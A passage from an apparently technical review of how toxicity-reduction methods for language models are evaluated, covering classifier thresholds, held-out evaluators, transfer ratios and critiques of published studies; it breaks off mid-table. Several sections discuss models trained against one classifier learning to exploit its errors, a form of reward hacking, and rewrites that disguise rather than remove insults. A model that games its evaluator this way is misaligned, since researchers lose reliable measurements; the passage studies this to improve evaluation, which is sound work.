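Researchers don't agree on a threshold even for a single classifier. A reply in Detoxify's GitHub discussion suggests 0.7 as a starting point, while *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for verifying language models, uses 0.5. When *BEAVER* raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 on one set of 318 prompts, the number that counted as risky for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201. Gemma-3-12B had a higher count than Qwen2.5-14B at 0.4 (251 against 245) but a lower one at 0.8 (227 against 230), so the threshold can determine which of two similar models looks safer.

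A better way to choose a threshold is to use texts that people have labelled, preferably outputs from the unmitigated model that aren't part of the test. The researcher scores these texts, calculates the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f at each threshold, and picks the threshold that meets a rule fixed beforehand, such as a false-positive rate of 5%. In this invented example, people have labelled 200 of 1,000 outputs as toxic. The last three columns show each evaluator's results if a mitigation halved toxicity without changing s or f.

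| Evaluator and threshold | s | f | Flagged before | Flagged after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction classifier, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20.0% | 12.5% | 38% |
| Held-out evaluator, 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 43.0% | 36.5% | 15% |
| Held-out evaluator, 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 19.6% | 12.3% | 37% |

The held-out evaluator has the same false-positive rate as the construction classifier when its threshold is 0.8, and the two then give consistent results. At 0.5, their results appear to conflict. A researcher who used 0.5 for both might conclude that the mitigation had exploited the construction classifier, although the whole difference comes from the threshold.

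Another rule is to set the threshold so that the classifier flags the same share of comments as human raters do. Yue and Vance do this by flagging the highest-scoring comments until they have flagged as many as the crowd called toxic. In a mitigation test, the researcher has to set this threshold on unmitigated text and then keep it. Resetting it on the mitigated text would flag the same share as before, so every mitigation would appear to fail.

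Evaluators can still flag the wrong texts after their flag rates are matched. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested tended to wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Even when the models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, their false-positive rates were between 3.3 and 5.1 times as high for comments containing at least four words like "you" or "your" as for comments without any. A mitigation could therefore lower the scores from all seven just by making a model address its reader less often.

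Researchers should report the mean score as well as the toxic rate, because one can change a lot while the other barely moves. As in the earlier three-prompt example, a small drop in scores near the threshold can cut the toxic rate sharply but hardly change the mean. Conversely, if every score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the mean halves while the toxic rate at a threshold of 0.5 stays at zero. When both fall by a similar proportion, the result is less likely to depend on where the threshold is set.

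A few texts can dominate the mean. In Zhou's pilot, Detoxify gave the outputs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a mean toxicity of only 0.0027, and the highest-scoring tenth accounted for about three quarters of that.

### Matched fluency and controls

Most mitigations have a strength setting, and turning it up usually lowers the toxicity scores but makes the text worse. Welbl and colleagues found that their reductions in measured toxicity came with a higher language-modelling loss, from which perplexity is calculated. If two methods run at whatever strengths their developers prefer, one may score lower on toxicity only because its developers accepted worse text.

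To compare methods fairly, a researcher can run each at several strengths on development prompts and choose the strengths that give the same perplexity. The researcher has to do this before the freeze and without the held-out evaluator. The lack of a significant difference in perplexity doesn't show that two methods are matched, because a small test will often miss a real difference. For a similar comparison, Zhou instead requires the whole 95% interval for the difference to fall within a tolerance fixed in advance.

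Perplexity can also miss bad writing, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Human raters can catch this if they score fluency separately from toxicity. *CausalDetox* (2026) instructs people to rate each output on both, in random order and without knowing which model wrote it. Welbl and colleagues asked separately whether the text was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent in topic and style.

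Even when fluency is matched, a mitigation may not work for the reason its developers give. Almost any disturbance changes what a model writes, and some disturbances will lower toxicity scores by accident. Developers can test for this by comparing the mitigation with a random intervention of equal size. If the mitigation pushes activations along a "toxicity direction", the control pushes them equally far in a random direction. If it weakens 1,000 chosen neurons, the control weakens 1,000 random ones by the same amounts. If it fine-tunes the model on selected documents, the control uses the same number of documents picked at random.

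Zhou's pilot included something close to such a control, though it was meant to check the statistics rather than test a mitigation. Zhou added random noise to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's input embeddings and scored one completion for each of 2,000 prompts with Detoxify. Noise at 25% of the embeddings' typical size lowered the mean toxicity score by 18%, from 0.00271 to 0.00222, but noise at 50% raised it to 0.00282. The lack of any trend suggests that the 18% reduction was largely chance, so a similar reduction from a mitigation in the same test would be weak evidence that the mitigation worked. Running several random interventions gives a better estimate of how large a chance reduction can be.

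A degraded model serves as a control for damage to the text. One version produces broken text, for example by sampling at a temperature high enough to match the mitigated model's perplexity. Another produces bland text, such as a remark about the weather in reply to every prompt. The bland version would get excellent toxicity and perplexity scores, so the test also needs to measure whether the continuation is relevant to the prompt. Agreement between evaluators doesn't show that the text is undamaged, since the two guard models in the previous section rated every output of a badly damaged Llama 3.2 safe.

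The next table gives invented results for a full test. Each score is the share of outputs flagged.

| Model | Perplexity | Construction classifier | Held-out evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mitigated | 30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Random intervention of equal size | 29 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Degraded to the same perplexity | 30 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

On the held-out evaluator, toxicity scores are 50% lower with the mitigation, 6% lower with the random intervention and 16% lower with the degraded model. Damage to the text could therefore explain some of the mitigation's effect, but probably not most of it. If the degraded model had scored 0.28, the mitigation would have had little advantage over raising the temperature.

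### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio expresses how much of the construction classifier's reduction carries over to the held-out evaluator. If C₀ and C₁ are the construction classifier's scores before and after the mitigation, and H₀ and H₁ are the held-out evaluator's, the ratio is

R = [(H₀ − H₁)/H₀] / [(C₀ − C₁)/C₀].

In the table above, the construction classifier's score falls by 75%, from 0.60 to 0.15, and the held-out evaluator's score falls by 50%, from 0.50 to 0.25. Dividing the second reduction by the first gives a ratio of 0.50/0.75, or 0.67. A ratio of 1 means both evaluators show the same relative reduction, 0 means the held-out evaluator shows none, and a negative ratio means its score went up.

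A transfer ratio means little without an account of how the two evaluators are related, so a ratio of 0.67 doesn't show that two thirds of the reduction is real. In the invented example from the section on agreement, one mitigation left the model as toxic as before. The construction classifier showed a 54% reduction and the evaluator with shared training sources showed 38%, for a ratio of 0.70. Another mitigation actually halved toxicity. The construction classifier showed a 70% reduction and the unrelated evaluator showed 43%, for a ratio of 0.62. The useless mitigation gets the higher ratio because its evaluator shares more errors with the construction classifier.

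The ratio also depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. Resampling the prompts, a method known as the bootstrap, gives an interval for it:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn prompt, take all of its continuations, mitigated and unmitigated, with the scores from both evaluators.
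3. Recalculate the four scores and the ratio.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

Resampling has to draw whole prompts rather than single continuations, because continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble one another. With 25 continuations per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between their labels, the standard error of the share flagged is about 2.4 times what it would be if all the continuations were independent. Yue and Vance likewise resample whole news articles, with all their comments, rather than single comments.

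By a rough calculation, if each prompt in the invented test has one continuation and the four scores vary independently, the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.58 to 0.76 with 1,000 prompts, and from about 0.38 to 0.95 with 100. The bootstrap interval would usually be narrower, since two evaluators' scores for the same texts tend to rise and fall together.

The interval covers only the choice of prompts and the sampling of continuations, so it doesn't account for evaluator errors that persist in every resample. If the researcher set the thresholds on a small labelled sample, the thresholds are uncertain too, and the researcher can include that uncertainty by resampling the labels and resetting the thresholds in each round. When the reduction measured by the construction classifier is close to zero, the ratio can swing from large positive to large negative values between rounds, so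 it's better to report the two reductions separately.

### Floors and thresholds in the ratio

The choice of threshold can distort the ratio even when both evaluators are sound. In the earlier threshold example, toxicity halved and neither evaluator's error rates changed, yet the ratio would be 0.40 if the held-out evaluator's threshold were 0.5 and 0.99 if it were 0.8. Reporting the ratio at several thresholds, and once for mean scores, shows how much it depends on the threshold.

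False positives distort the measured reduction when toxicity is rare, because the flagged share can't fall below the false-positive rate. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are toxic and a mitigation removes them all. A construction classifier with s = 0.85 and f = 0.01 flags 2.7% of outputs before the mitigation and 1% after, a 63% reduction. A held-out evaluator with the same sensitivity but f = 0.05 flags 6.6% before and 5% after, a 24% reduction. The transfer ratio is 0.39, even though the mitigation removed every toxic output without exploiting the construction classifier's errors. The Rogan-Gladen correction would fix this example, but only if the false-positive rate stays the same after the mitigation.

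Low starting scores are common. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, found that 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs from non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. If a mitigation halved that rate in a test of 1,000 outputs, the count would fall from 42 to 21, and the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 16% to 70%. Newer models leave even less room for a reduction, as Zhou's mean score of 0.0027 shows.

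Welbl and colleagues had the same problem when their strongest mitigations reduced the toxic rate to 0.01 or less for some kinds of prompt. They questioned whether further improvements in an imperfect classifier's scores were meaningful, and turned to human ratings. Prompts that provoke more toxicity leave more for a mitigation to reduce, but the result then applies to those prompts and not to ordinary use.

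### Keeping scores comparable over time

All of these comparisons depend on an evaluator giving the same text the same score before and after the mitigation. Perspective's scores for the same text often changed because Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* measured the effect by rescoring old texts with Perspective in 2023.

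When RealToxicityPrompts came out in 2020, 21,744 of its prompts counted as toxic. After rescoring, 11,676 did, a fall of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Only 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic. Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the scores for several prompts with crude compound words rose from low to high. But even if a newer version of the classifier is more accurate, its scores can't be compared with those from an older version.

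Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a benchmark that had been adding models for about six months. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction (the share of continuations above the threshold) changed for 13 models. This changed the ranks of 24 models, because a model's rank also changes when another moves past it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd as its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

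If the results are split by type of prompt, the prompts need rescoring as well as the continuations. Many prompts in the old "toxic" group no longer count as toxic, and models respond to them with less toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the toxic fraction for text-curie-001 rose to 0.128, the third different result from the same outputs.

Mitigation researchers often copy a rival method's published score instead of scoring its outputs again. UDDIA, a mitigation published months before the study, had an average maximum toxicity of 0.332 in its own paper and 0.236 after rescoring. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with the published figure could have claimed a 29% improvement even if the method was no better than UDDIA.

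Pozzobon and colleagues recommend releasing the generated texts with their scores, recording when they were scored, and always rescoring a rival's outputs. For benchmarks that keep growing, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of control texts whenever a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the older results need rescoring too. A control set would work equally well for a language model judge accessed through a company's API.

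Rescoring outputs with Perspective will soon be impossible. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February, isn't helping users move to another tool, and will keep the service running only until 31 December 2026. A team that still has access and wants Perspective scores for a mitigation has to generate and score its outputs before then. It should also score the unmitigated outputs and the controls, because it can't add those scores later.

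Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent Perspective about 6.2 million records from 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and Civil Comments, and archived the scores they obtained for 5.9 million of them. For each record, the archive gives scores for toxicity and five narrower attributes, along with the time of the query, which is the closest available substitute for a Perspective version number. It doesn't contain the texts, so users have to match the scores to the original datasets, some of which may no longer be complete.

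Researchers can use the archive to relate a new classifier to Perspective. They could run the new classifier on the archived datasets and find the threshold at which it flags as many texts as Perspective did, or see which kinds of text the two score differently. But the archive contains only past scores, so they can't use it to score the outputs of a newly mitigated model. Someone could train an imitation of Perspective on the archived scores, but it would inherit Perspective's errors and add its own, most likely on text unlike anything in the 77 datasets. Hartmann and colleagues advise using the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights reported alongside them.

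## What published held-out tests have found

In the tests described below, mitigations mostly still lower toxicity when it is scored by classifiers that played no part in building them. Claims that one mitigation beats another are less well supported. The tests also differ in which problems they could have revealed, because some of the held-out classifiers were trained on the same labels as the classifier used to build the mitigation, and one of them is probably meant for a language other than English.

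### TIDE's lead over its closest rival

TIDE adjusts a prompt's embeddings to lower the Perspective score. Write X for the embeddings and Φ(X) for the score of the continuation that the model writes from them. With N noisy copies of the embeddings, TIDE's estimate of the direction in which the score rises fastest is

g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

Here Uᵢ is the random noise in copy i, and μ sets its size. Each copy's noise is weighted in proportion to the change it made in the score, with a positive weight if the score rose and a negative one if it fell. Each step against g has a fixed length, and the search stops after at most ten rounds.

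For GPT-2 Large, N is 8 and the average search takes 3.17 rounds, so Perspective scores roughly 29 continuations per search. Some of the improvement could come just from making that many attempts. A natural control would sample continuations from the unmodified model until one scores below 0.5, but none of the six rival methods that Saglam and Kalogerias tested does this.

The competing method that came closest on toxicity and fluency together was reward-augmented decoding (RAD). It uses a separate reward model to score possible continuations while the language model is writing, and favours words that lead to better scores. Raising β, the setting that controls RAD's strength, lowers toxicity but makes the text less fluent.

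Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the same continuations with Detoxify to test whether TIDE's advantage depended on Perspective. For each language model, they compared TIDE with the version of RAD whose perplexity was closest to TIDE's. The next table shows average maximum toxicity on the 1,199 "challenging" prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations per prompt. The leads are calculated from the published scores.

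| Model (RAD's β) | Perspective: TIDE / RAD | TIDE's lead | Detoxify: TIDE / RAD | TIDE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (75) | 0.184 / 0.194 | 5% | 0.123 / 0.127 | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B (10) | 0.144 / 0.275 | 48% | 0.091 / 0.237 | 62% |
| Gemma 2-2B (50) | 0.151 / 0.206 | 27% | 0.112 / 0.145 | 23% |
| GPT-2 Large (50) | 0.156 / 0.209 | 25% | 0.114 / 0.121 | 6% |

TIDE generally has a lower toxicity score than RAD, but the size of the gap varies a lot. On Gemma 2, the gap is nearly as large under Detoxify as under Perspective. On Llama 3.1, the two methods are almost tied under both classifiers, and TIDE's mean toxicity under Perspective is slightly higher (0.164 against RAD's 0.150).

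TIDE's lead over RAD on Qwen3 grows when Detoxify scores the text, but the comparison uses RAD's mildest setting, β = 10, which barely reduces toxicity. That setting came closest to TIDE's perplexity of 4.20, which no version of RAD matched. The unmodified model's perplexity was slightly worse than TIDE's, at 4.28. Raising β to 50 lowers RAD's Perspective score from 0.275 to 0.174 but raises its perplexity from 4.41 to 5.18.

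On GPT-2 Large, most of TIDE's lead over RAD disappears, leaving a 6% gap in Detoxify score. RAD could probably close that gap with only a small increase in perplexity. Raising its β from 50 to 75 lowers its Perspective score by 24% and raises its perplexity from 5.50 to 6.25. If its Detoxify score fell in proportion, RAD would match TIDE at a perplexity of about 5.7, compared with TIDE's 5.5.

The published averages fit three possible explanations for the shrinking lead. First, TIDE may have found some continuations whose toxicity Perspective underrates, which is the failure a held-out test should expose. Second, Detoxify may favour RAD. Saglam and Kalogerias don't say what data RAD's reward model was trained on, but if it was Jigsaw's comments, then Detoxify, though held out for TIDE, shares training data with RAD. Third, Detoxify may separate mildly rude texts less sharply than Perspective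 does, so any two methods with fairly mild outputs would get similar scores.

The smallest leads could also be due to chance. Saglam and Kalogerias ran significance tests on the Perspective results but give no confidence intervals for Detoxify. If the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, the standard error of the average difference over 1,199 prompts would be about 0.006. The leads on Llama 3.1 (0.004) and GPT-2 Large (0.007) would then be about one standard error or less, while those on Gemma 2 (0.033) and Qwen3 (0.146) would be much too large to attribute to chance.

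### The missing toxic rate

TIDE's most impressive result is its toxic rate, the share of prompts that led GPT-2 Large to write a toxic continuation. As scored by Perspective, this rate was 0.3% with TIDE and 12.0% with RAD. It would be the most useful number to check with another classifier, because TIDE's search aims at the threshold that defines it. However, the Detoxify results include only average maximum toxicity.

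That average puts only a loose limit on the toxic rate. With an average maximum of 0.114, the toxic rate could be zero, if every continuation scored below 0.5, or almost any rate up to 23% (0.114/0.5). If Detoxify gave most texts a score close to either 0 or 1, its toxic rates would be about 11% for TIDE and 12% for RAD, and TIDE's fortyfold advantage would disappear. Anyone with the saved scores could find the actual rates by counting the prompts whose maximum score crossed the threshold.

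In a second experiment, Saglam and Kalogerias ran TIDE at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's choice of words more random, and drew 25 continuations per prompt. GPT-2 Large's toxic rate fell from 0.991 to zero, so none of about 30,000 continuations crossed the threshold. The same problem arises here because all the published toxicity scores for this experiment come from Perspective, which had also guided the search.

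The rescoring suggests that much of TIDE's overall reduction carries over to Detoxify, but calculating an exact transfer ratio would require the unmitigated model's score from both classifiers. Saglam and Kalogerias say that the unmitigated models score about the same on Detoxify as on Perspective, but don't give the figures. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE cuts the Perspective score by 74%, from 0.591 to 0.156. If the Detoxify score also started at 0.591, it fell by 81%, which gives a ratio of 1.10. If it started at only 0.30, it fell by 62%, which gives a ratio of 0.84.

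Under the grades of separation described earlier, Detoxify counts only as a different model with the same labels. The test makes it unlikely that TIDE merely exploits quirks in one network, but it can't show whether TIDE steers models towards hostile text that Jigsaw's raters would also have missed.

Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that "the gains transfer across scorers", which is fair for average toxicity and these two scorers. They also suggest that detoxification "appears largely resolved by TIDE" among methods that steer a model through its embeddings, but almost all the evidence for that comes from Perspective.

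### A reward model checked by three other classifiers

The evaluator can be more independent of the mitigation when the classifier used to build the mitigation has no link to Jigsaw. In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, write less toxic text. The reward came from LFTW, the Dynabench hate speech classifier trained partly on examples that people wrote to trick it.

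Detoxification is only one of the tasks in the paper. Its main subject is how a small set of data that represents the real goal can guide training on a larger, less suitable set. For detoxification, each training step works roughly like this:

1. The model continues 256 prompts, and LFTW scores the continuations.
2. Hu and colleagues calculate ĝ, the change to the model's weights that would most improve a target, for instance the expected LFTW reward on a separate batch of prompts.
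3. For each training continuation, they calculate gᵢ, the change to the weights that it would cause by itself. If the inner product of gᵢ and ĝ is negative, the continuation would push the model away from the target, so they drop it.
4. They update the model on the remaining continuations with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The tests covered two versions of this filter. The global version makes one decision about each continuation for the whole model, while the layer-wise version decides separately for each layer, so a continuation can change some layers and not others. The tests compared both versions with standard PPO, which uses every continuation, and with IIF, an existing method that filters the batch before training.

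When the target is the expected reward, LFTW influences training through both the reward and the filter. Training therefore pushes the filtered models harder than the standard one toward text that LFTW rates as non-toxic, so it is more important to test them with something other than LFTW.

During training, Hu and colleagues measured toxicity with a classifier called DaNLP/da-electra-hatespeech-detection. At the end, they generated new continuations for 500 evaluation prompts and scored them with four classifiers: da-electra, LFTW itself, toxic-bert (one of the Detoxify models) and s-nlp/roberta_toxicity_classifier. The scores are mean probabilities of toxicity, averaged over five training runs. These are the results from LFTW and da-electra when the target was the expected reward on separate prompts:

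| Classifier | Standard PPO | IIF | Global filter | Layer-wise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFTW (construction classifier) | 0.20% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| da-electra | 6.98% | 1.71% | 0.84% | 0.68% |

Compared with standard PPO, the layer-wise filter lowers the score by about 90% on both classifiers, for a transfer ratio of 1.0. The global filter lowers it by 95% on LFTW and 88% on da-electra, for a ratio of 0.93. For IIF, the reductions are 95% and 76%, and the ratio is 0.79. (The LFTW scores are so close to zero that rounding affects these figures a little.)

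The improvement also appears on the other two classifiers. In related runs that used the training continuations to define the target, toxic-bert's score fell from 0.85% with standard PPO to between 0.06% and 0.07% with the three filtering methods. Hu and colleagues report that all three methods did about ten times better than standard PPO on both toxic-bert and s-nlp.

This is stronger evidence than a Detoxify score gives for TIDE. Toxic-bert and s-nlp were trained on Jigsaw's comments, while LFTW was trained on different texts, with different labellers and a narrower definition centred on hatred of particular groups. Both classifiers are therefore well separated from the reward, but because they share that training source, their agreement should count as little more than one second opinion. Toxic-bert is the better check, because s-nlp and LFTW both use RoBERTa as their base model.

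### What the four classifiers leave open

The comparison with standard PPO shows the extra benefit of filtering, which is what Hu and colleagues wanted to measure. It doesn't show how much reinforcement learning itself reduced toxicity. The results chart includes the untuned model, but the table of scores starts with standard PPO.

The absolute gain is also small. A mean probability of 0.85% is equivalent to about four clearly toxic continuations out of 500, and the filters remove nearly all of that. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 0.85% is an average over five training runs with a standard error of 0.21 points.

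A more serious possibility is that the filtered models write blander text, which none of the four classifiers would penalise. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its target in this experiment was a KL divergence of 70, about seven times that of choosing the best of 60,000 answers. That leaves room for a large change in how the model writes. The classifiers' agreement would be more convincing alongside a measure of whether the continuations still make sense.

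On da-electra, the global and layer-wise filters clearly beat IIF, with scores of 0.84% and 0.68% against 1.71%. Hu and colleagues report that the differences between the three methods on toxic-bert and s-nlp are within the noise. The results on those two classifiers therefore confirm that filtering beats standard PPO, but not that the global or layer-wise filter beats IIF. They don't rule that out either, because scores of 0.06% and 0.07% are so low that one method could hardly do better than another.

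In other runs, the filter favoured continuations that improved PPO's own training loss instead of the expected reward. This at first appeared to produce a gain that the other classifiers did not confirm. With one version of the filter, LFTW's score fell to 0.06%, from 0.20% for standard PPO. Da-electra's score rose from 6.98% to 7.99%, and toxic-bert's fell only from 0.85% to 0.64%.

If the LFTW gain were real, the rise in the da-electra score would suggest that the model had learned to exploit LFTW. But the da-electra score has a standard error of 2.26 points, so the rise means little. The LFTW gain itself may not be real. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an approximation of the filter that takes less compute, LFTW's score was 0.24%, slightly worse than with standard PPO, so the gain was probably unstable even on the construction classifier. Hu and colleagues don't claim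 that filtering helps much with this target.

### An evaluator probably built for Danish

Da-electra, Hu and colleagues' main evaluator, is separate from LFTW but may not validly measure toxicity in English. It is very likely a Danish model scoring English text, because "da" is the standard code for Danish and Hu and colleagues describe toxic-bert and s-nlp, by contrast, as English classifiers.

The evaluator and the reward model both came from an example published with TRL, a software library for reinforcement learning, rather than being picked for this experiment. Earlier work on IIF had followed the same example. An evaluator can spread this way from one paper to the next without anyone checking whether it suits the task. Using the same evaluator makes results easier to compare, but if it measures toxicity poorly, the comparisons will be unreliable too.

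Hu and colleagues call da-electra independent of the reward model, which is true in the sense that nobody used its scores to train the language model. A coin toss would be independent in the same sense, but it would show no improvement. Da-electra shows a 90% reduction, so it must be responding to something in the English text. It might recognise English swearwords that also appear in Danish, and it might also be reacting to features of style unrelated to toxicity.

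Da-electra's scores are high enough to raise some doubt about their accuracy. With standard PPO, its average is 6.98%, compared with 0.85% for toxic-bert. The layer-wise filter lowers da-electra's score by 6.3 points. If toxic-bert's figure is roughly right, most of that drop must come from false positives that disappeared as the language model's writing changed. Da-electra could instead be catching a lot of toxic English that toxic-bert misses, but that seems less likely for a Danish classifier.

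Researchers could easily test this by running da-electra on English texts that people have already labelled. They could also translate the continuations into Danish and check whether the scores change.

The improvement over standard PPO also appears in toxic-bert and s-nlp scores, so it doesn't depend on da-electra. The advantage over IIF does depend on da-electra, as does the claim that the filters reduce toxicity faster than IIF. With the expected-reward target, the global and layer-wise filters reduced toxicity to 3% after an average of 10 to 18 training steps, compared with 38 to 45 for IIF, but the 3% was measured with da-electra.

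### People disagree with a held-out ranking

An older study shows that even a held-out classifier for the right language can rank mitigations differently from human readers. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) tested CF-Detox, a method that rewrites toxic texts instead of changing a model. The method could also be applied to a model's output as a last step.

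CF-Detox begins by working out which words did most to make a classifier label the text toxic. It hides those words, has a language model suggest replacements, and searches for the version with the lowest cost:

cost = −(p − αd)

Here p is the classifier's probability that the new text is non-toxic, and d measures how far the meaning has moved. It equals (1 − s)/2, where s is the similarity between the old and new texts. With α set to 0.3, p counts for far more than d. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.86, about what CF-Detox achieved on one dataset, incurs a penalty of only 0.02, so the search would accept that loss of meaning to make the text just over two percentage points more likely to count as non-toxic.

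Bhan and colleagues note that this kind of search resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone makes small changes to a text to fool a classifier. They warn that a dishonest user could use a detoxification tool to disguise toxic text. The same could happen by accident, because the smallest change that gets a text past the classifier may hide an insult instead of removing it.

They therefore steered the rewriting with one classifier and tested the results with another, toxic-bert. They tried both BERT and a smaller relative, DistilBERT, as the steering classifier. The rewrites came from three datasets of offensive text, including DynaHate, a set of hateful comments that are hard for classifiers to detect. Here is the share that toxic-bert still labelled toxic:

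| Method | DynaHate | Microaggressions | Social Bias Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 7.7% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| ParaGeDi | 10.1% | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| CF-Detox steered by BERT | 17.1% | 4.9% | 12.4% |
| CF-Detox steered by DistilBERT | 18.1% | 8.2% | 15.8% |
| MaRCo | 29.8% | 17.9% | 29.8% |

On all three datasets, toxic-bert flagged more of the rewrites steered by DistilBERT than of those steered by BERT. DistilBERT was also less accurate on the training task (90.2% against 94.1%). This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger reward models are more robust to optimisation, though the difference on DynaHate is only one point.

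Bhan and colleagues don't report how the steering classifiers scored the final rewrites, so the transfer ratio can't be calculated. It is also uncertain whether those classifiers are separate from toxic-bert. The paper describes their training data only as a toxicity dataset from Kaggle, which hosted Jigsaw's competitions. If the comments were Jigsaw's, CF-Detox and toxic-bert share their labels.

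Five annotators then ranked the rewrites of 20 texts from each dataset by toxicity, with the rewrites shuffled so that their order didn't reveal the method. On DynaHate, the annotators agreed with toxic-bert that CondBERT's rewrites were the least toxic. But they ranked ParaGeDi's rewrites as more toxic than those from CF-Detox and MaRCo, while toxic-bert rated ParaGeDi's as less toxic. On Social Bias Frames, they saw no clear difference between the three methods, although toxic-bert flagged 30% of MaRCo's rewrites and 8% of ParaGeDi's.

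How the methods work may explain this. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole text and changes most of its words, so it may remove the rude vocabulary but leave the hostility. CF-Detox and MaRCo replace only a few words. A classifier that gives too much weight to vocabulary would underrate the toxicity of ParaGeDi's paraphrases, and might overrate the toxicity of the other rewrites because of harmless words they kept.

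This evidence is only suggestive. Toxic-bert's figures for DynaHate cover 662 texts and the human rankings only 20 of them, so the two could differ partly because of which texts the annotators saw. Comparing the rankings with toxic-bert's scores on the same 20 texts would rule that out. With so few texts, the lack of a clear difference on Social Bias Frames doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

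Bhan and colleagues conclude that CF-Detox offers a different compromise between toxicity, meaning and fluency than its rivals do. The results support this, since CF-Detox kept more of the original wording and meaning on every dataset. They also show the limits of the automatic test. By toxic-bert's scores, ParaGeDi removed more toxicity from DynaHate than CF-Detox did, but the annotators thought the opposite.

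### Comparing the tests

In these papers, "held-out" sometimes refers to the text rather than the evaluator. Hu and colleagues use the word for prompts they set aside to guide the filter, but LFTW also scores the continuations of those prompts. Bhan and colleagues stress that their steering classifiers were trained on different datasets from the ones they rewrote. Both precautions provide new text without providing a new evaluator.

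The table below adds two tests from earlier sections, AurA from *Whispering Experts* and the weight edits from *Where Does Toxicity Live?*. No mitigation in the six rows loses its whole benefit under an evaluator that is both valid and well separated. That is mildly encouraging, but few of the tests use such an evaluator. Researchers can also decide whether to publish a held-out test after seeing the result, so failures may be underrepresented.

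| Test | What built the mitigation | Held-out evaluator | Separation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saglam and Kalogerias, TIDE | Perspective scores | Detoxify | Different model, same labels | Low average toxicity confirmed. Lead over RAD clear on two of four models. Toxic rate not reported |
| Hu and colleagues, filtered training | LFTW scores | toxic-bert and s-nlp | Different texts, labellers and definition | Gain over standard PPO confirmed. Lead over IIF not confirmed |
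| Hu and colleagues, filtered training | LFTW scores | da-electra | Separate, but probably a Danish model | Both gains appear, but the evaluator's validity is doubtful |
| Bhan and colleagues, CF-Detox | BERT or DistilBERT trained on Kaggle data | toxic-bert | Different model, possibly the same labels | Between 82% and 95% of rewrites pass. Annotators reverse part of the ranking |
| Suau and colleagues, AurA | Jigsaw's labelled sentences | s-nlp | Different model, same labels | Toxicity falls by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Annotators also prefer the result |
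| Beniwal and Singh, TRNE | Examples from RealToxicityPrompts and ParaDetox | Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard | Different labels, but both guards helped to choose the settings | The guards disagree widely, with reductions of 100% and 12% for Gemma |

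## Checking the evaluators against human ratings

Most of the tests in the previous section compare one automatic evaluator with another. To find out how often an evaluator is wrong, researchers need people to label some of the texts it scored, including some from the mitigated model. A published accuracy figure or a labelled sample of unmitigated output is not enough, because an evaluator's error rates can differ between readers' comments and model output, and a mitigation can change them again.

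### High scores after strong mitigation

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues ran an early and unusually detailed human check of three mitigations on a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters. They filtered its training data with Perspective, filtered its output with a separate BERT classifier, and used PPLM, which steers the model with a small classifier trained on its internal state. The BERT classifier was trained on Civil Comments and the PPLM classifier on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. Both therefore shared Jigsaw's labels with Perspective, which also scored the results.

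Together, the three mitigations reduced the toxic rate, as scored by Perspective, from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic ones. To see whether people agreed with these scores, the researchers took 300 continuations from each version of the model and had at least three raters, from a pool of 49, judge each one. A random sample would have contained very few high-scoring texts, so they drew 30% of the sample from texts scoring above 0.5 and corrected for this in the averages.

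The raters confirmed that the mitigations reduced toxicity. Versions of the model with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human ratings too. But as the mitigation got stronger, high scores for individual texts became unreliable. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the average human rating fell to nearly zero while the average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85, according to the summary Welbl and colleagues published on DeepMind's website.

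Many of the remaining high scores were plain mistakes. Perspective gave 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style beer and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the unmitigated model to 30.2% after the strictest filtering of the training data.

The next table gives the rank correlation between each classifier's scores and the human ratings of individual texts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the classifier and the raters ranked the texts in the same order.

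| Version of the model | BERT classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
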